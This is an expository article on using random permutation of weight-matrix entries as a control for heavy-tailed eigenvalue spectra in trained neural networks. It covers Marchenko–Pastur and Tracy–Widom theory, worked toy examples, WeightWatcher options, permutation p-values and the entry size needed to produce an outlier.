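# Shuffling the entries of trained weight matrices as a control for heavy-tailed spectra

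## Weight spectra, heavy tails and what a shuffle removes

Researchers often study a trained neural network layer through the singular values of its weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. In many trained networks, the largest singular values are far larger than those of a random matrix of the same size and scale. Training may have produced them by coordinating many individually unremarkable entries, but a few very large entries would also produce them, wherever they were in the matrix. Researchers can tell these cases apart with a control experiment called shuffling, in which they permute the entries at random, recompute the singular values and compare them with the originals.

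### Singular values and the empirical spectral density

Let W be a weight matrix with N rows and M columns, where N ≥ M (otherwise we transpose W, which does not change its nonzero singular values). The largest singular value is the maximum length of Wv over unit vectors v. The second is the maximum over unit vectors orthogonal to the v that attained the first, and each later one, down to the M-th, is the maximum over unit vectors orthogonal to all the earlier choices of v.

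The M × M matrix X = WᵀW/N is usually more convenient to work with. Its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of W, divided by N. Its (j, k) entry is the inner product of columns j and k of W, divided by N, so the off-diagonal entries measure how much the columns overlap. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney therefore call X a correlation matrix in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the paper that started this line of research.

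Rearranging the entries of a matrix can change its spectrum. Suppose W has rows (2, 2) and (0, 0), and X = WᵀW/2. Every entry of X is then 2, and its eigenvalues are 4 and 0. If one of the 2s in W moves so that the rows are (2, 0) and (0, 2), X becomes twice the identity matrix and both eigenvalues are 2.

The empirical spectral density (ESD) is the histogram of the M eigenvalues of X. *Random matrix theory* (Baron, 2026) defines it formally for a general symmetric matrix by placing a spike of equal weight at each eigenvalue, which amounts to a histogram with infinitely narrow bins. The ESD is useful because for large random matrices it hardly varies from one draw to the next. It settles to a smooth curve that depends on few properties of the entries.

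### The Marchenko–Pastur law and its edge

When the entries are independent, with mean zero and finite variance σ², and the matrix grows with M/N held fixed, the limiting curve is the Marchenko–Pastur (MP) law. Its density is

ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πσ²(M/N)λ) for λ₋ ≤ λ ≤ λ₊, and zero elsewhere,

with edges λ± = σ²(1 ± √(M/N))². The upper end, λ₊, is the bulk edge.

This example and the larger ones below use N = 1,000 and M = 250. With σ = 1, √(M/N) is ½ and the law runs from 0.25 to 2.25. The density at λ = 1 is about 0.62, so a window of width 0.1 around 1 should hold roughly 250 × 0.1 × 0.62 ≈ 15 of the 250 eigenvalues. Doubling σ would multiply both edges by four.

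The Marchenko-Pastur (MP) theorem doesn't require the entries to be Gaussian or even fully independent. In *A short proof of the Marchenko-Pastur theorem*, Yaskov (2015) proves it for independent rows with fairly general dependence among the entries within each row. A good MP fit is therefore weaker evidence of randomness than it looks. Martin and Mahoney likewise note that a trained layer can fit the law well and still contain structure too weak to show in the ESD.

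The largest eigenvalue of a finite, purely random matrix fluctuates slightly around λ₊. After centring and rescaling, it approximately follows the Tracy–Widom distribution, a skewed bell-shaped curve. *Accuracy of the Tracy-Widom limits for the extreme eigenvalues* (Ma, 2012) gives the centring and scaling constants for Gaussian entries. For N = 1,000 and M = 250, the centre is 2.248 and the scale is 0.0216. The Tracy–Widom distribution has a median of −1.27 and a 99th percentile of 2.02, so the largest eigenvalue is typically about 2.22 and exceeds 2.29 in only one matrix in a hundred. The approximation is already good at 100 × 25, where 98.9 per cent of Ma's 40,000 simulated matrices fell below the nominal 99 per cent point.

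The fluctuation scale shrinks as M^(−2/3) when the ratio M/N stays fixed. At 16,000 × 4,000 it is 0.0034. For weight matrices of ordinary size, even an eigenvalue a few per cent above the bulk edge is therefore hard to attribute to chance, if σ is correct and the entries have light tails. An eigenvalue that exceeds the edge by more than this fluctuation is an outlier.

### Heavy tails in trained layers

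Freshly initialised layers have random entries and follow the MP law closely, but trained layers often deviate from it. Martin and Mahoney compared LeNet5, a digit recogniser from 1998 that they retrained, with newer networks such as AlexNet, the image classifier of 2012. LeNet5's first fully connected layer is a 2,450 × 500 matrix. An MP curve ending near 3.5 fitted most of its ESD, with a little mass leaking past the edge and a few clear outliers from about 5 to about 25. AlexNet's fully connected layers had no visible bulk edge, and the density decayed gradually into a long upper tail.

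They described such tails by a power law, density ~ λ^(−α), where α is the spectral exponent. Estimating α is itself difficult. The share of tail eigenvalues above λ falls as λ^(1−α), so doubling λ halves that share if α = 2 and quarters it if α = 3. The fitted exponents for AlexNet's three fully connected layers were 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02. Across 24 layers of image classifiers and 82 layers of language-processing networks, more than 80 per cent of the fitted exponents lay between 2 and 4.

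Heavy-tailed self-regularization (HTSR) is the account that Martin and Mahoney built on these observations. It sorts layers into "5+1" phases by the look of the ESD:

- Random-like: the MP law fits.
- Bleeding-out: some mass sits just past the bulk edge.
- Bulk+spikes: a few outliers stand clear of a good MP bulk, as in LeNet5.
- Bulk-decay: the edge itself begins to dissolve.
- Heavy-tailed: no MP fit is reasonable, as in AlexNet's second and third fully connected layers.
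- Rank-collapse, the "+1": many eigenvalues fall to zero, a degenerate case that they associate with too much regularization.

Reducing the batch size, the number of training examples used for each update, was enough to move one layer of a small network through the five main phases. The layer's spectrum was random-like at a batch size of 250, had spikes at 32, and was close to heavy-tailed at 2. Test accuracy rose as the batch size fell.

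Later versions of the theory rely more on the exponent α. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) summarises the bands as weakly heavy-tailed above 6, heavy-tailed from 2 to 6, and very heavy-tailed from 1 to 2, and associates the last band with overfitting. Martin (2026), in *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, reduces the scheme to α above, near and below 2, and treats 2 as the practical optimum. The boundary at 2 cannot be very sharp in practice, since the 2018 fits gave exponents between 1.95 and 1.98 for three layers of the well-regarded VGG image classifiers.

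For shuffling, the relevant claim in HTSR is that the heavy tail is a trace of learned correlation. On this account, entries all over the matrix come to depend on one another during training, and the dependence shows up as large eigenvalues. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) and an outside exposition, *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025), both restate the theory in these terms. The eigenvalues alone do not establish that the tail comes from learned correlation.

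### A model with heavy-tailed entries

The mathematics dates from the 1990s, when, as Martin recounts, physicists noticed that a random matrix whose entries follow a power law also has a power-law spectrum. This can happen without any correlation between the entries. Suppose the entries are independent and P(|entry| > x) ~ x^(−ν), where ν is the entry tail index and a smaller ν means more extreme entries. A sufficiently large entry of size x, if it is the only large one in its row and column, produces an eigenvalue of X near x²/N. The chance of an eigenvalue above λ from this source therefore falls as λ^(−ν/2), and the spectral exponent is α = 1 + ν/2.

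*Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* (2026) summarises two of the theorems that followed. Belinschi, Dembo and Guionnet proved that for ν below 2, where the variance is infinite, the ESD converges to a heavy-tailed limit different from the MP law. Auffinger, Ben Arous and Péché showed that the largest eigenvalues of heavy-tailed matrices follow Fréchet statistics, which are also power-law, rather than Tracy–Widom statistics.

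Martin and Mahoney used this theory to classify trained layers. They distinguished entries with ν below 2, between 2 and 4, and above 4, and asked which class of random matrix a given layer's ESD resembled. The limiting ESD for the middle class is the MP law, not the power law they list, because the variance is finite when ν exceeds 2. As N grows, the number of outliers increases roughly as N^(2−ν/2), while their share of all eigenvalues shrinks as N^(1−ν/2). For ν = 2.5 the share falls as N^(−1/4), so going from 1,000 rows to 16,000 only halves it. The tail is therefore still clearly visible at the sizes of real layers, which is why the simulations in the 2018 paper show one.

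They then overlaid the ESD of AlexNet's last layer on that of a random matrix of the same shape with independent power-law entries, ν = 2.5, and judged the two alike. They did not conclude that AlexNet's weights had such entries, writing that a heavy-tailed ESD does not necessarily imply heavy-tailed matrix elements. They used the random matrix as a stand-in for a strongly correlated one. The journal version, Martin and Mahoney (2021), also models the learned signal with heavy-tailed entries and attributes that signal to "correlations arising at all size scales".

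It is legitimate to model correlated weights using a matrix with independent, heavy-tailed entries, but the model is awkward as evidence about causes because the two kinds of matrix would respond to a shuffle in opposite ways. Shuffling independent entries drawn from a common distribution gives a matrix with exactly the same probability distribution, so the heavy tail remains. If AlexNet's tail comes from correlation among light-tailed entries, a shuffle should remove it.

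Others in the same school have recognized that heavy-tailed spectra may have more than one cause. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (Hodgkinson and Mahoney, 2020) lists strong correlations in the weight matrices, heavy-tailed distributions of the individual weights, or some combination. Its analysis of stochastic training showed that heavy-tailed weights are at least possible. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) favors structure as the explanation. It sets independent heavy-tailed entries aside because entries in real networks are not independent, and because earlier measurements found that the entries of trained weight matrices are not heavy-tailed even where the spectra are. It instead proposes a family of random matrices in which the tail grows heavier as the matrix acquires more structure, whatever the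 distribution of its elements. Martin likewise writes that in HTSR the elements "should not be strongly heavy-tailed".

But that is a generalisation about well-trained models, so the origin of a heavy tail still needs to be checked in each matrix. Prakash and Martin, in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), describe training that makes a few weights abnormally large. These weights produce spikes in the spectrum that survive a shuffle, and Martin calls such spikes "correlation traps". Training dynamics do not point to a single cause of heavy tails either. *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026) surveys explanations based on gradient noise, but also describes experiments by Kothapalli and colleagues in which large steps with no gradient noise first created a spike and later a heavy-tailed ESD.

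### Two toy matrices with the same outlier

Two artificial matrices isolate the two causes. Both start as 1,000 × 250 matrices of independent standard normal entries, so the bulk edge is 2.25.

For the pattern matrix, give every row a sign and every column a sign, half of them plus and half minus. Add 0.2 to each entry whose row and column signs agree and subtract 0.2 from each entry whose signs differ. No single entry gives this away, because a shift of 0.2 is small against a standard deviation of 1. Taken together the shifts form a matrix of rank one whose single nonzero singular value, the spike strength θ, is 0.2 × √250,000 = 100. For noise with σ = 1 plus a rank-one matrix, Martin and Mahoney give the position of the outlier as

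λ = (M/N + θ²/N)(1 + N/θ²), provided that θ exceeds (NM)^(1/4).

Here (NM)^(1/4) is about 22, so the condition holds easily, and the outlier lies at (0.25 + 10)(1 + 0.1) ≈ 11.3, five times the bulk edge.

The extreme-entry matrix keeps the random numbers except at three positions, chosen at random in different rows and columns, where the entries are set to 100. Each of these entries is also approximately a rank-one matrix with θ = 100 added to the noise, so the same formula applies and the ESD has three outliers near 11.3. An outlier's position alone is not enough to tell which matrix it came from.

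Now shuffle both. In the pattern matrix the shifts of 0.2 are still present, one in every entry, but they no longer line up along rows and columns. They behave as a little extra noise. The variance of the entries is 1.04, the bulk edge for the shuffled matrix is 1.04 × 2.25 = 2.34, and the largest eigenvalue is typically about 2.31. The outlier has gone. In the extreme-entry matrix the three large entries land somewhere else and produce outliers near 11.3 all over again. They have no choice: the largest eigenvalue of X is at least the squared length of any column of W divided by N, and a column containing 100 contributes at least 100²/1,000 = 10. (In about 1.5 per cent of shuffles two of the three meet in one row or column, and their outliers merge into a single one near 21.)

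| | Pattern matrix | Extreme-entry matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Largest entry, in absolute value | about 5 | 100 |
| Kurtosis of the entries (normal = 3) | 3.0 | about 960 |
| Sum of the eigenvalues of X | about 260 | about 280 |
| Outliers before the shuffle | one, near 11.3 | three, near 11.3 |
| Outliers after the shuffle | none | three, near 11.3 |

For these two matrices, the kurtosis of the entries, given in the kurtosis row, would be enough without a shuffle. But real layers can have both moderately heavy-tailed entries and correlations, and then kurtosis doesn't measure how much of the spectrum the large entries account for. How large an entry must be to produce an outlier depends on the shape of the matrix and on σ.

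### What a global shuffle keeps and what it destroys

A global shuffle is a uniformly random permutation of all NM entries. It keeps the matrix's shape and every entry value, so it also keeps any quantity computed from the values regardless of their positions, including the mean m, the variance, the kurtosis, the largest entry, any estimate of ν, and the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries).

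The shuffle reduces to chance level whatever depends on which entries share a row or a column. This includes the overlaps between columns, where the pattern matrix had its structure, and the lengths and averages of individual rows and columns. An outlier that came from one unusually large column of moderate entries would therefore normally vanish too, so an outlier's disappearance does not by itself demonstrate a pattern spread over the whole matrix. Two columns of a shuffled matrix still overlap a little, as any two columns of random numbers do.

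One property of the spectrum survives every permutation exactly. The sum of the eigenvalues of X is its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. The j-th diagonal entry is the squared length of column j of W divided by N. Adding these up over all columns gives

λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_M = tr X = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ² = ‖W‖²/N,

where ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm. The right-hand side is a sum over all entries that ignores their positions, so no permutation can change it. A shuffle can only redistribute a fixed total among the M eigenvalues.

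A bound follows at once. For any vector v, vᵀXv = ‖Wv‖²/N, where ‖Wv‖ is the length of Wv. This is never negative, so X has no negative eigenvalues. If M nonnegative numbers have a fixed sum, none of them can exceed the sum, and the largest is at least the average. Hence, before and after any shuffle,

‖W‖²/(NM) ≤ λ₁ ≤ ‖W‖²/N.

In the 2 × 2 example, the eigenvalues add up to 4 in both arrangements. The largest eigenvalue is 4 in one arrangement, the maximum possible, and 2 in the other, which is the average and the minimum possible.

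The positions of the entries affect the spectrum through its second moment. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is tr X² = (1/N²) Σⱼₖ (wⱼ·wₖ)², where wⱼ is the j-th column of W. This sum includes the squared overlap of every pair of columns, so for fixed column lengths, more overlap makes the spectrum more uneven, which is the precise sense in which correlation produces large eigenvalues.

The fixed total also explains why the bulk edge of the pattern matrix rose from 2.25 to 2.34 under the shuffle. Before the shuffle, a single eigenvalue accounted for 11.3 of the total of 260. The shuffle spread most of that across the other 249 eigenvalues, which widened the bulk. Martin and Mahoney observe the same effect in trained layers, where the variance measured on a shuffled matrix slightly overestimates the variance of the original bulk. Their rule of thumb is to subtract the sum of the outliers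 divided by M, the number of eigenvalues. For the pattern matrix that gives 1.04 − 11.3/250 ≈ 0.995, close to the true noise variance of 1.

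## Running a global shuffle and reading the result

Shuffling a matrix takes a few lines of code. People tend to make mistakes before the shuffle, when deciding which weights belong in one matrix, and after it, when deciding what to compare the shuffled eigenvalues with.

### Choosing the matrix

A global shuffle treats all positions as interchangeable, so the matrix should hold weights of one kind. The attention layers of a transformer have separate query, key and value weights, but many implementations store all three in a single fused matrix. Suppose each block is 768 × 768 with independent normal entries, and σ is 1 in the query and key blocks and 2 in the value block. The fused 2,304 × 768 matrix contains no correlation, yet its eigenvalues run up to about 6.1. A shuffle scatters the larger value weights, so the variance becomes 2 everywhere and the edge falls to 2(1 + √(1/3))² ≈ 5.0.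 The lost part of the upper spectrum could easily be mistaken for a product of learning. Splitting the matrix into its three blocks before shuffling avoids the problem. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, report query, key and value matrices separately for a small transformer trained on modular addition.

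A convolutional layer is a four-way array (output channels, input channels, kernel height, kernel width) that can be split into matrices in more than one way. With 512 output channels, 256 input channels and a 3 × 3 kernel, it can become nine 512 × 256 slices, one per kernel position, or a single 2,304 × 512 matrix. For σ = 1 the bulk edge is 2.91 for each slice and 2.16 for the single matrix, so an outlier count means little unless the choice is stated. WeightWatcher, the open-source program that Martin maintains for analysing layer spectra, uses slices. According to PyPI's *WeightWatcher* page, which carries the project's README, current versions pool the eigenvalues of all slices into one ESD unless `pool=False` is set. If the slices have different variances, no single MP curve fits the pooled ESD, so it is safer to shuffle and test each slice separately.

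LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, adds to W a product BA of two thin matrices, and the combined matrix W + BA is a better candidate for shuffling than BA alone. WeightWatcher has an option for analysing BA. Ecosyste.ms' *The WeightWatcher tool for predicting the accuracy of Deep Neural Networks* reposts the README for version 0.7.5.5, which describes it. If BA has rank 16, then X has at most 16 nonzero eigenvalues, but shuffling BA almost always gives a matrix of full rank. The two spectra will therefore differ enormously whatever the update learned, because the parametrization forces the low rank.

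### The procedure

1. Orient the matrix so that N ≥ M, and convert it to 32-bit or 64-bit floating point.
2. Record N, M, the mean m, the standard deviation and the largest absolute entry. The mean matters because a nonzero mean can produce an outlier in every shuffle.
3. Compute the singular values of W, square them and divide by N.
4. Flatten W into a list of NM numbers, permute the list uniformly at random, and reshape it to N × M.
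5. Compute the eigenvalues again. Their sum should match the sum from step 3 up to rounding error.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 B times with fresh permutations, and keep the random seed and all B results.
7. Compare the shuffled spectra with the MP law, and the original spectrum with the shuffled ones.

If only the largest eigenvalue is of interest, the whole thing fits in a few lines of Python:

```
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
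N, M = W.shape                                  # N >= M
top = lambda A: np.linalg.norm(A, 2)**2 / N     # largest eigenvalue of X
t0 = top(W)
t = [top(rng.permutation(W.ravel()).reshape(N, M)) for _ in range(B)]
p = (1 + sum(x >= t0 for x in t)) / (B + 1)
```

The call to `ravel`, which flattens the matrix, is essential because NumPy's `permutation` and `shuffle` reorder only whole rows of a two-dimensional array. Reordering rows does not change WᵀW, so every "shuffled" spectrum would equal the original and every outlier would appear to survive. The check in step 5 does not catch this error, since the sum is right in either case.

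Published work often uses only one shuffle. In the procedure that Prakash and Martin tabulate, you shuffle a layer, compute its spectrum, fit the MP law, and count the eigenvalues beyond its edge. When they repeated the shuffle on the same checkpoints, the counts changed slightly, but the checkpoints with outliers were still clearly separate from those without. This suggests that one shuffle is enough to detect outliers as large as theirs, but an outlier close to the edge can appear in one shuffle and not in the next.

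### Two levels to compare with

WeightWatcher flags an eigenvalue of the shuffled matrix when

λ > λ₊ + Δ,

where λ₊ is the edge of an MP curve fitted to the shuffled ESD and Δ allows for Tracy–Widom fluctuation. Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, a long theoretical paper on HTSR, give the same rule. The size of Δ still has to be chosen. For a 1,000 × 250 matrix with σ = 1, an allowance of one Tracy–Widom scale unit puts the threshold at 2.27, which about 4 per cent of purely random matrices exceed. Using the 99th percentile puts it at 2.29. R-universe's *RMTstat* package has functions for these quantiles at a given matrix size. For very large outliers the choice hardly matters: Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, plot one near 10^6.5 beside a bulk with a fitted σ of about 0.99.

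The other reference level comes from the shuffles. Each of the B shuffles gives a largest eigenvalue, and the test is whether the original matrix's largest eigenvalue stands out from these B values.

Comparing a shuffled spectrum with the MP edge tests whether the entry values produce an outlier even when randomly arranged. Comparing the original spectrum with those of its shuffles tests whether the arrangement adds anything. Both toy matrices from the previous section have an outlier far above the MP edge, but only the pattern matrix's outlier stands out from the spectra of its own shuffles.

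The bulk edge and the largest shuffled eigenvalue are easy to confuse. Martin and Mahoney defined the MP soft rank as the bulk edge divided by the largest eigenvalue of the original matrix. WeightWatcher also computes a version that uses the largest shuffled eigenvalue in place of the edge, and Martin and Hinrichs call the two mostly equivalent for large matrices. They are equivalent when the shuffled matrix has no outliers, but for the extreme-entry matrix, the soft rank is 0.20 by the first definition and about 1 by the second.

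### Fitting the bulk when some entries are extreme

The MP edge is proportional to σ², so an error in estimating σ shifts the threshold. Extreme entries inflate the estimate if it is computed from the variance of all the entries. In the extreme-entry matrix, three entries of 100 among 250,000 add 3 × 100²/250,000 = 0.12 to a variance of 1, which moves the edge from 2.25 to 2.52. The three outliers at 11.3 are still far above the edge, but a smaller outlier can be missed. By the outlier formula of the previous section, a fourth entry of 30 would produce an eigenvalue near (0.25 + 0.9)(1 + 1/0.9) ≈ 2.43, which is above the true edge but below the inflated one.

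A simple remedy is to alternate between finding outliers and refitting. The eigenvalues of the extreme-entry matrix add up to 280. Removing three outliers of 11.28 each leaves about 246.2, and dividing by the 247 remaining eigenvalues gives a variance of 0.997 and an edge of 2.24. This edge is close to the correct threshold, so the next pass detects the outlier at 2.43. Matching the median eigenvalue to the median of the MP law gives a similar correction in one step, because a few outliers barely change the median.

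WeightWatcher also fits σ to the bulk of the shuffled ESD. Published results should include this fitted value with the outlier count. For the last checkpoint of a small digit classifier, the 2025 paper by Prakash and Martin gives the fitted σ as 0.949 in a table and about 2 in the accompanying text. The edges computed from these two values differ by a factor of 4.4. The outliers plotted for that checkpoint all lie above 100, which is beyond both edges, but the choice of σ could change whether weaker outliers are counted.

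The same paper checks the fits with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the eigenvalues and that of the fitted MP law. The gap was 0.012 early in training, 0.021 at peak test accuracy and 0.304 at the end, with p-values of about 1, about 1 and 0.00002. The test detects outliers poorly. Eigenvalues of a random matrix repel one another and follow the limiting curve much more closely than independent draws would, so the test, which assumes independent draws, gives p-values near 1 for any ordinary random matrix. The layer also has only 200 eigenvalues, and the nine outliers the program found can add at most 0.045 to the gap. Most of the 0.304 must therefore come from a bulk that does not follow the fitted curve, which is a reason to check the fit before relying on its edge.

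### What WeightWatcher reports

The control is one option of the program's main function:

```
details = watcher.analyze(randomize=True, mp_fit=True, plot=True)
```

For each layer, `randomize` shuffles the matrix element by element and plots the original ESD in green, the shuffled one in red and the largest shuffled eigenvalue as an orange line. The `mp_fit` option fits an MP curve to both spectra. The results arrive as a table with one row per layer:

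- `num_spikes` and `mp_sigma` are the outlier count and fitted σ of the original matrix.
- `rand_num_spikes` and `rand_mp_sigma` are their counterparts for the shuffled matrix. The README also uses the name `num_rand_spikes` for the number of correlation traps, so it is worth checking which column an installed version produces.
- `max_rand_eval` is the largest eigenvalue of the shuffled matrix.
- `rand_distance` measures how far apart the original and shuffled ESDs are.

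By default, the analysis skips matrices with fewer than 50 eigenvalues, which are too few for a power-law fit. A separate function, `SVDSharpness`, removes correlation traps after each pass through the training data or after training. According to its PyPI page, this is like clipping the weights at a threshold set using random matrix theory.

Prakash and Martin used *weightwatcher* 0.7.5.5 in both papers. The download tracker pepy.tech lists a newer release, 0.7.7, from February 2026, but 0.7.5.5 still made up 85 per cent of recent downloads. The documented columns hold one shuffled value per layer and no p-value, so getting a p-value requires running the repeated shuffles separately.

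### The permutation p-value

Choose a statistic T that is large when the original has the kind of structure being sought, such as the largest eigenvalue. Compute it for the original and for B shuffles. Then

p = (1 + number of shuffles with T at least as large as the original's) / (B + 1).

The 1 in the numerator counts the original arrangement, which is one of the possible permutations. Without it, p could be zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. With 99 shuffles the smallest possible p is 1/100 = 0.01, and with 999 it is 0.001. For the pattern matrix, 99 shuffles give p = 0.01. If 40 of 99 shuffles of the extreme-entry matrix reach its original value, p = 0.41.

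The null hypothesis is that the entries are exchangeable, meaning that permuting their positions leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Given the list of values, every arrangement is then equally likely, so the original matrix is a uniformly random arrangement, just as each shuffle is. Among B + 1 such matrices, the chance that the original ranks in the top k is k/(B + 1), or less if ties count against it. So under the null hypothesis, p is 0.05 or lower at most 5 per cent of the time. The argument uses no limit theorem and makes no assumption about tails, so the test is exact even for a 20 × 10 matrix or for entries with infinite variance, where the MP edge is unreliable.

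Shuffled entries are exchangeable, which is a weaker condition than independence. The 2025 paper by Prakash and Martin describes them as "i.i.d. by construction", which is not quite right, because a shuffle draws the values without replacement. Their 2026 paper treats the shuffle this way. Every shuffle of the extreme-entry matrix contains exactly three entries of 100, whereas independent draws from the same values would give a varying number, and about 5 per cent of the matrices would contain none. Sampling without replacement is an advantage for the test because it holds the values fixed and varies only their positions.

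A small p-value is evidence against exchangeability, but learned correlation is not the only possible cause. The entries of the fused random matrix above are not exchangeable because its blocks have different variances. Rows or columns that start at different scales have the same effect. Some networks begin training with orthogonal columns of equal length. Before training, the eigenvalues of such a matrix are all equal, while those of its shuffles spread over the whole MP range. A test on the largest eigenvalue would not detect this difference, because the original's is smaller than the shuffles', but a test on the distance between spectra would. If the initial checkpoint is available, running the same test on it is an easy way to find out how much of the departure was there from the start.

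The p-value also has a floor, 0.01 with 99 shuffles, so it cannot be used to rank strong effects. An original with λ₁ = 2.6 and one with λ₁ = 11.3 would both give 0.01 if all their shuffles stayed near 2.3. In a large layer, where chance fluctuation is a fraction of a per cent, even a trivial departure can reach the floor. It is better to also report the ratio of the original's value to the median shuffled value, which for the pattern matrix is 11.3/2.31 ≈ 4.9.

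### Choosing the statistic

The largest eigenvalue is quick to compute, needs no bulk fit and is sensitive to a single strong direction, but one extreme entry can hide everything else. If an entry of 150 is added to the pattern matrix, the largest eigenvalue is near 23.8 in the unshuffled matrix and in nearly every shuffle, so the test misses the pattern. The pattern still shows in the second-largest eigenvalue, which is 11.3 in the unshuffled matrix and about 2.3 in the shuffles. Looking at the first several eigenvalues is therefore sensible, provided that the number is fixed in advance. Testing ten of them and quoting the smallest p-value gives false positives more often than that p-value implies.

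An outlier count can detect several directions at once, but it depends on the fitted edge and produces many ties because it is a small whole number. The count should use the same threshold for the original and the shuffles, and the edge fitted to the shuffled matrix is the natural choice. A heavy-tailed original may have no recognisable bulk to fit, and stretching the fitted curve to cover its tail would make the count too low.

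Distances between ESDs depend on the whole spectrum. Martin and Hinrichs use the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original and shuffled histograms, a symmetric measure that is zero when the two are identical. It detects changes in the bulk well but a lone outlier poorly, because one eigenvalue out of 250 makes up 0.4 per cent of the histogram whether it lies at 3 or at 300. A single distance also needs calibration, because even two shuffles of the same matrix never have identical spectra. It can be calibrated by averaging all B + 1 histograms, including the original's, and computing each matrix's distance from that average. Averaging only the shuffled histograms would make the shuffles look closer to the average than they should, and the test would no longer be exact.

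### Testing many layers

A large language model can have 200 weight matrices, and if all of them were exchangeable, a test at the 0.01 level would still flag two on average. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate by the number of tests, requires p ≤ 0.05/200 = 0.00025, and reaching that takes at least 3,999 shuffles per matrix. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the expected share of false alarms among the flagged matrices, is less strict when many matrices depart from the null. At a 5 per cent rate with 99 shuffles each, it flags the matrices with the smallest possible p-value, 0.01, if there are at least 40 of them. Testing the slices of a 3 × 3 convolution kernel separately multiplies the number of tests by nine.

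Chance outliers in the shuffled spectra are easier to rule out. If a layer's entries have light tails and mean zero, each shuffle has about a 1 per cent chance of crossing a 99 per cent threshold, and crossings in different shuffles are nearly independent. Requiring an outlier in more than half of, say, 20 shuffles leaves practically no false alarms, even over thousands of layers. A single shuffle per layer would give about two false alarms in 200 layers.

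### The four outcomes

With one threshold for both spectra and the more-than-half rule for the shuffles, every layer falls into one of four cells.

| | No outlier after shuffling | Outlier after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier in the original | The arrangement produced it: correlated entries, or a row, column or block of larger scale | The entry values are enough to produce one: extreme entries or a nonzero mean. Structure may be present as well |
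| No outlier in the original | No structure strong enough to show at the top of the spectrum | Rare: the original arrangement keeps large entries apart |

Martin and Hinrichs illustrate the top row with two spectra labelled as the second fully connected layer of VGG16. In the first, the original ESD has a long heavy tail, the shuffled ESD follows an MP curve, and the largest shuffled eigenvalue is at the bulk edge. They interpret this layer as well trained, with a tail that comes from correlation. In the second, their example of a correlation trap, the original ESD closely resembles the shuffled ESD except for a small shelf of eigenvalues on the right, and the largest shuffled eigenvalue lies just past that shelf.

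The bottom left cell does not rule out learning, since a pattern too weak to produce an outlier leaves a shuffle nothing to remove.

Several moderately large entries can put a layer in the bottom right cell. One very large entry cannot, because it produces an outlier in any position. For example, suppose a 1,000 × 250 matrix of standard normal noise contains ten entries of 20, all in different rows and columns. Each is below the critical strength of about 22 and produces no outlier alone. When a shuffle puts two of them in the same row or column, they act together as a spike of strength 20√2 ≈ 28 and produce an eigenvalue near 2.36, just over the threshold. This happens in about one shuffle in five, so a single unlucky shuffle would put the layer in this cell, but the more-than-half rule would keep it out. With more such entries, the collisions become routine. The case is realistic, since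 Prakash and Martin found in their 2026 experiments that several large or moderately large entries cause a trap more often than one extraordinary entry does.

Equal outlier counts before and after a shuffle don't show that the outliers have the same cause. Suppose two entries in the same column of the pattern matrix are set to 100. The original then has two outliers, one near 21.3 from the two large entries acting together and one near 11.3 from the pattern. A shuffle destroys the pattern and almost always moves the large entries into different columns, where each produces its own outlier near 11.3. Both matrices then have two outliers, including at least one near 11.3, but that eigenvalue comes from 250,000 small shifts in the original and from a single large entry after the shuffle.

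## How large an entry must be to make an outlier

In a 1,000 × 250 matrix of standard normal noise, an entry of 100 produces an outlier after every shuffle, while a lone entry of 20 produces none. The threshold depends only on the matrix's shape and σ, so one can predict before shuffling which outliers extreme entries will cause.

### One entry as a rank-one spike

Suppose a shuffle puts an extreme entry w in row i and column j, and the other entries behave like independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Then w acts as a rank-one spike of strength θ = |w| added to the noise, as in the extreme-entry matrix.

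Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out what a few spikes do to the largest singular values of a big random matrix. For a point z above all the singular values s of the noise, they define a function D(z) as the product of two averages of z/(z² − s²). One average runs over the M singular values, and the other runs over the same values padded with N − M zeros. A spike of strength θ produces a separate singular value at the point z where

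D(z) = 1/θ².

D(z) is largest at the edge of the noise spectrum and falls towards zero as z grows. If 1/θ² is above that maximum, the equation D(z) = 1/θ² has no solution, and the largest singular value stays at the edge. The threshold is the value of θ at which 1/θ² equals the maximum. It is positive for ordinary noise because the density of singular values falls to zero at the edge, which keeps the averages in D(z) finite there.

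For Gaussian noise with entry variance 1/N, and with c = M/N, the maximum of D is 1/√c. A spike therefore needs θ > c^(1/4), and the square of the singular value it produces is (1 + θ²)(c + θ²)/θ². To apply this to W, divide the whole matrix by σ√N. The noise then has variance 1/N and the spike has strength |w|/(σ√N), so the condition becomes |w|/(σ√N) > (M/N)^(1/4), or

|w| > σ(NM)^(1/4).

Multiplying the squared singular value by σ² gives the position of the outlier in the spectrum of X:

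λ = (σ²M/N + w²/N)(1 + σ²N/w²) = w²/N + σ²(1 + M/N) + σ⁴M/w².

With σ = 1, this is the formula used earlier for the pattern matrix. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the threshold is 64σ. An entry of 128σ produces an outlier at 4σ² + 2σ² + 0.25σ² = 6.25σ², above the bulk edge of 4σ². In a 784 × 200 matrix, such as the first layer of a small digit classifier, the threshold is only about 20σ.

If the 16.8 million entries of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix are drawn from a normal distribution, the largest is typically about 5.5σ, far below the threshold. An entry can be as large as 30σ, which would look extreme in a histogram, without producing an outlier in a matrix of this size.

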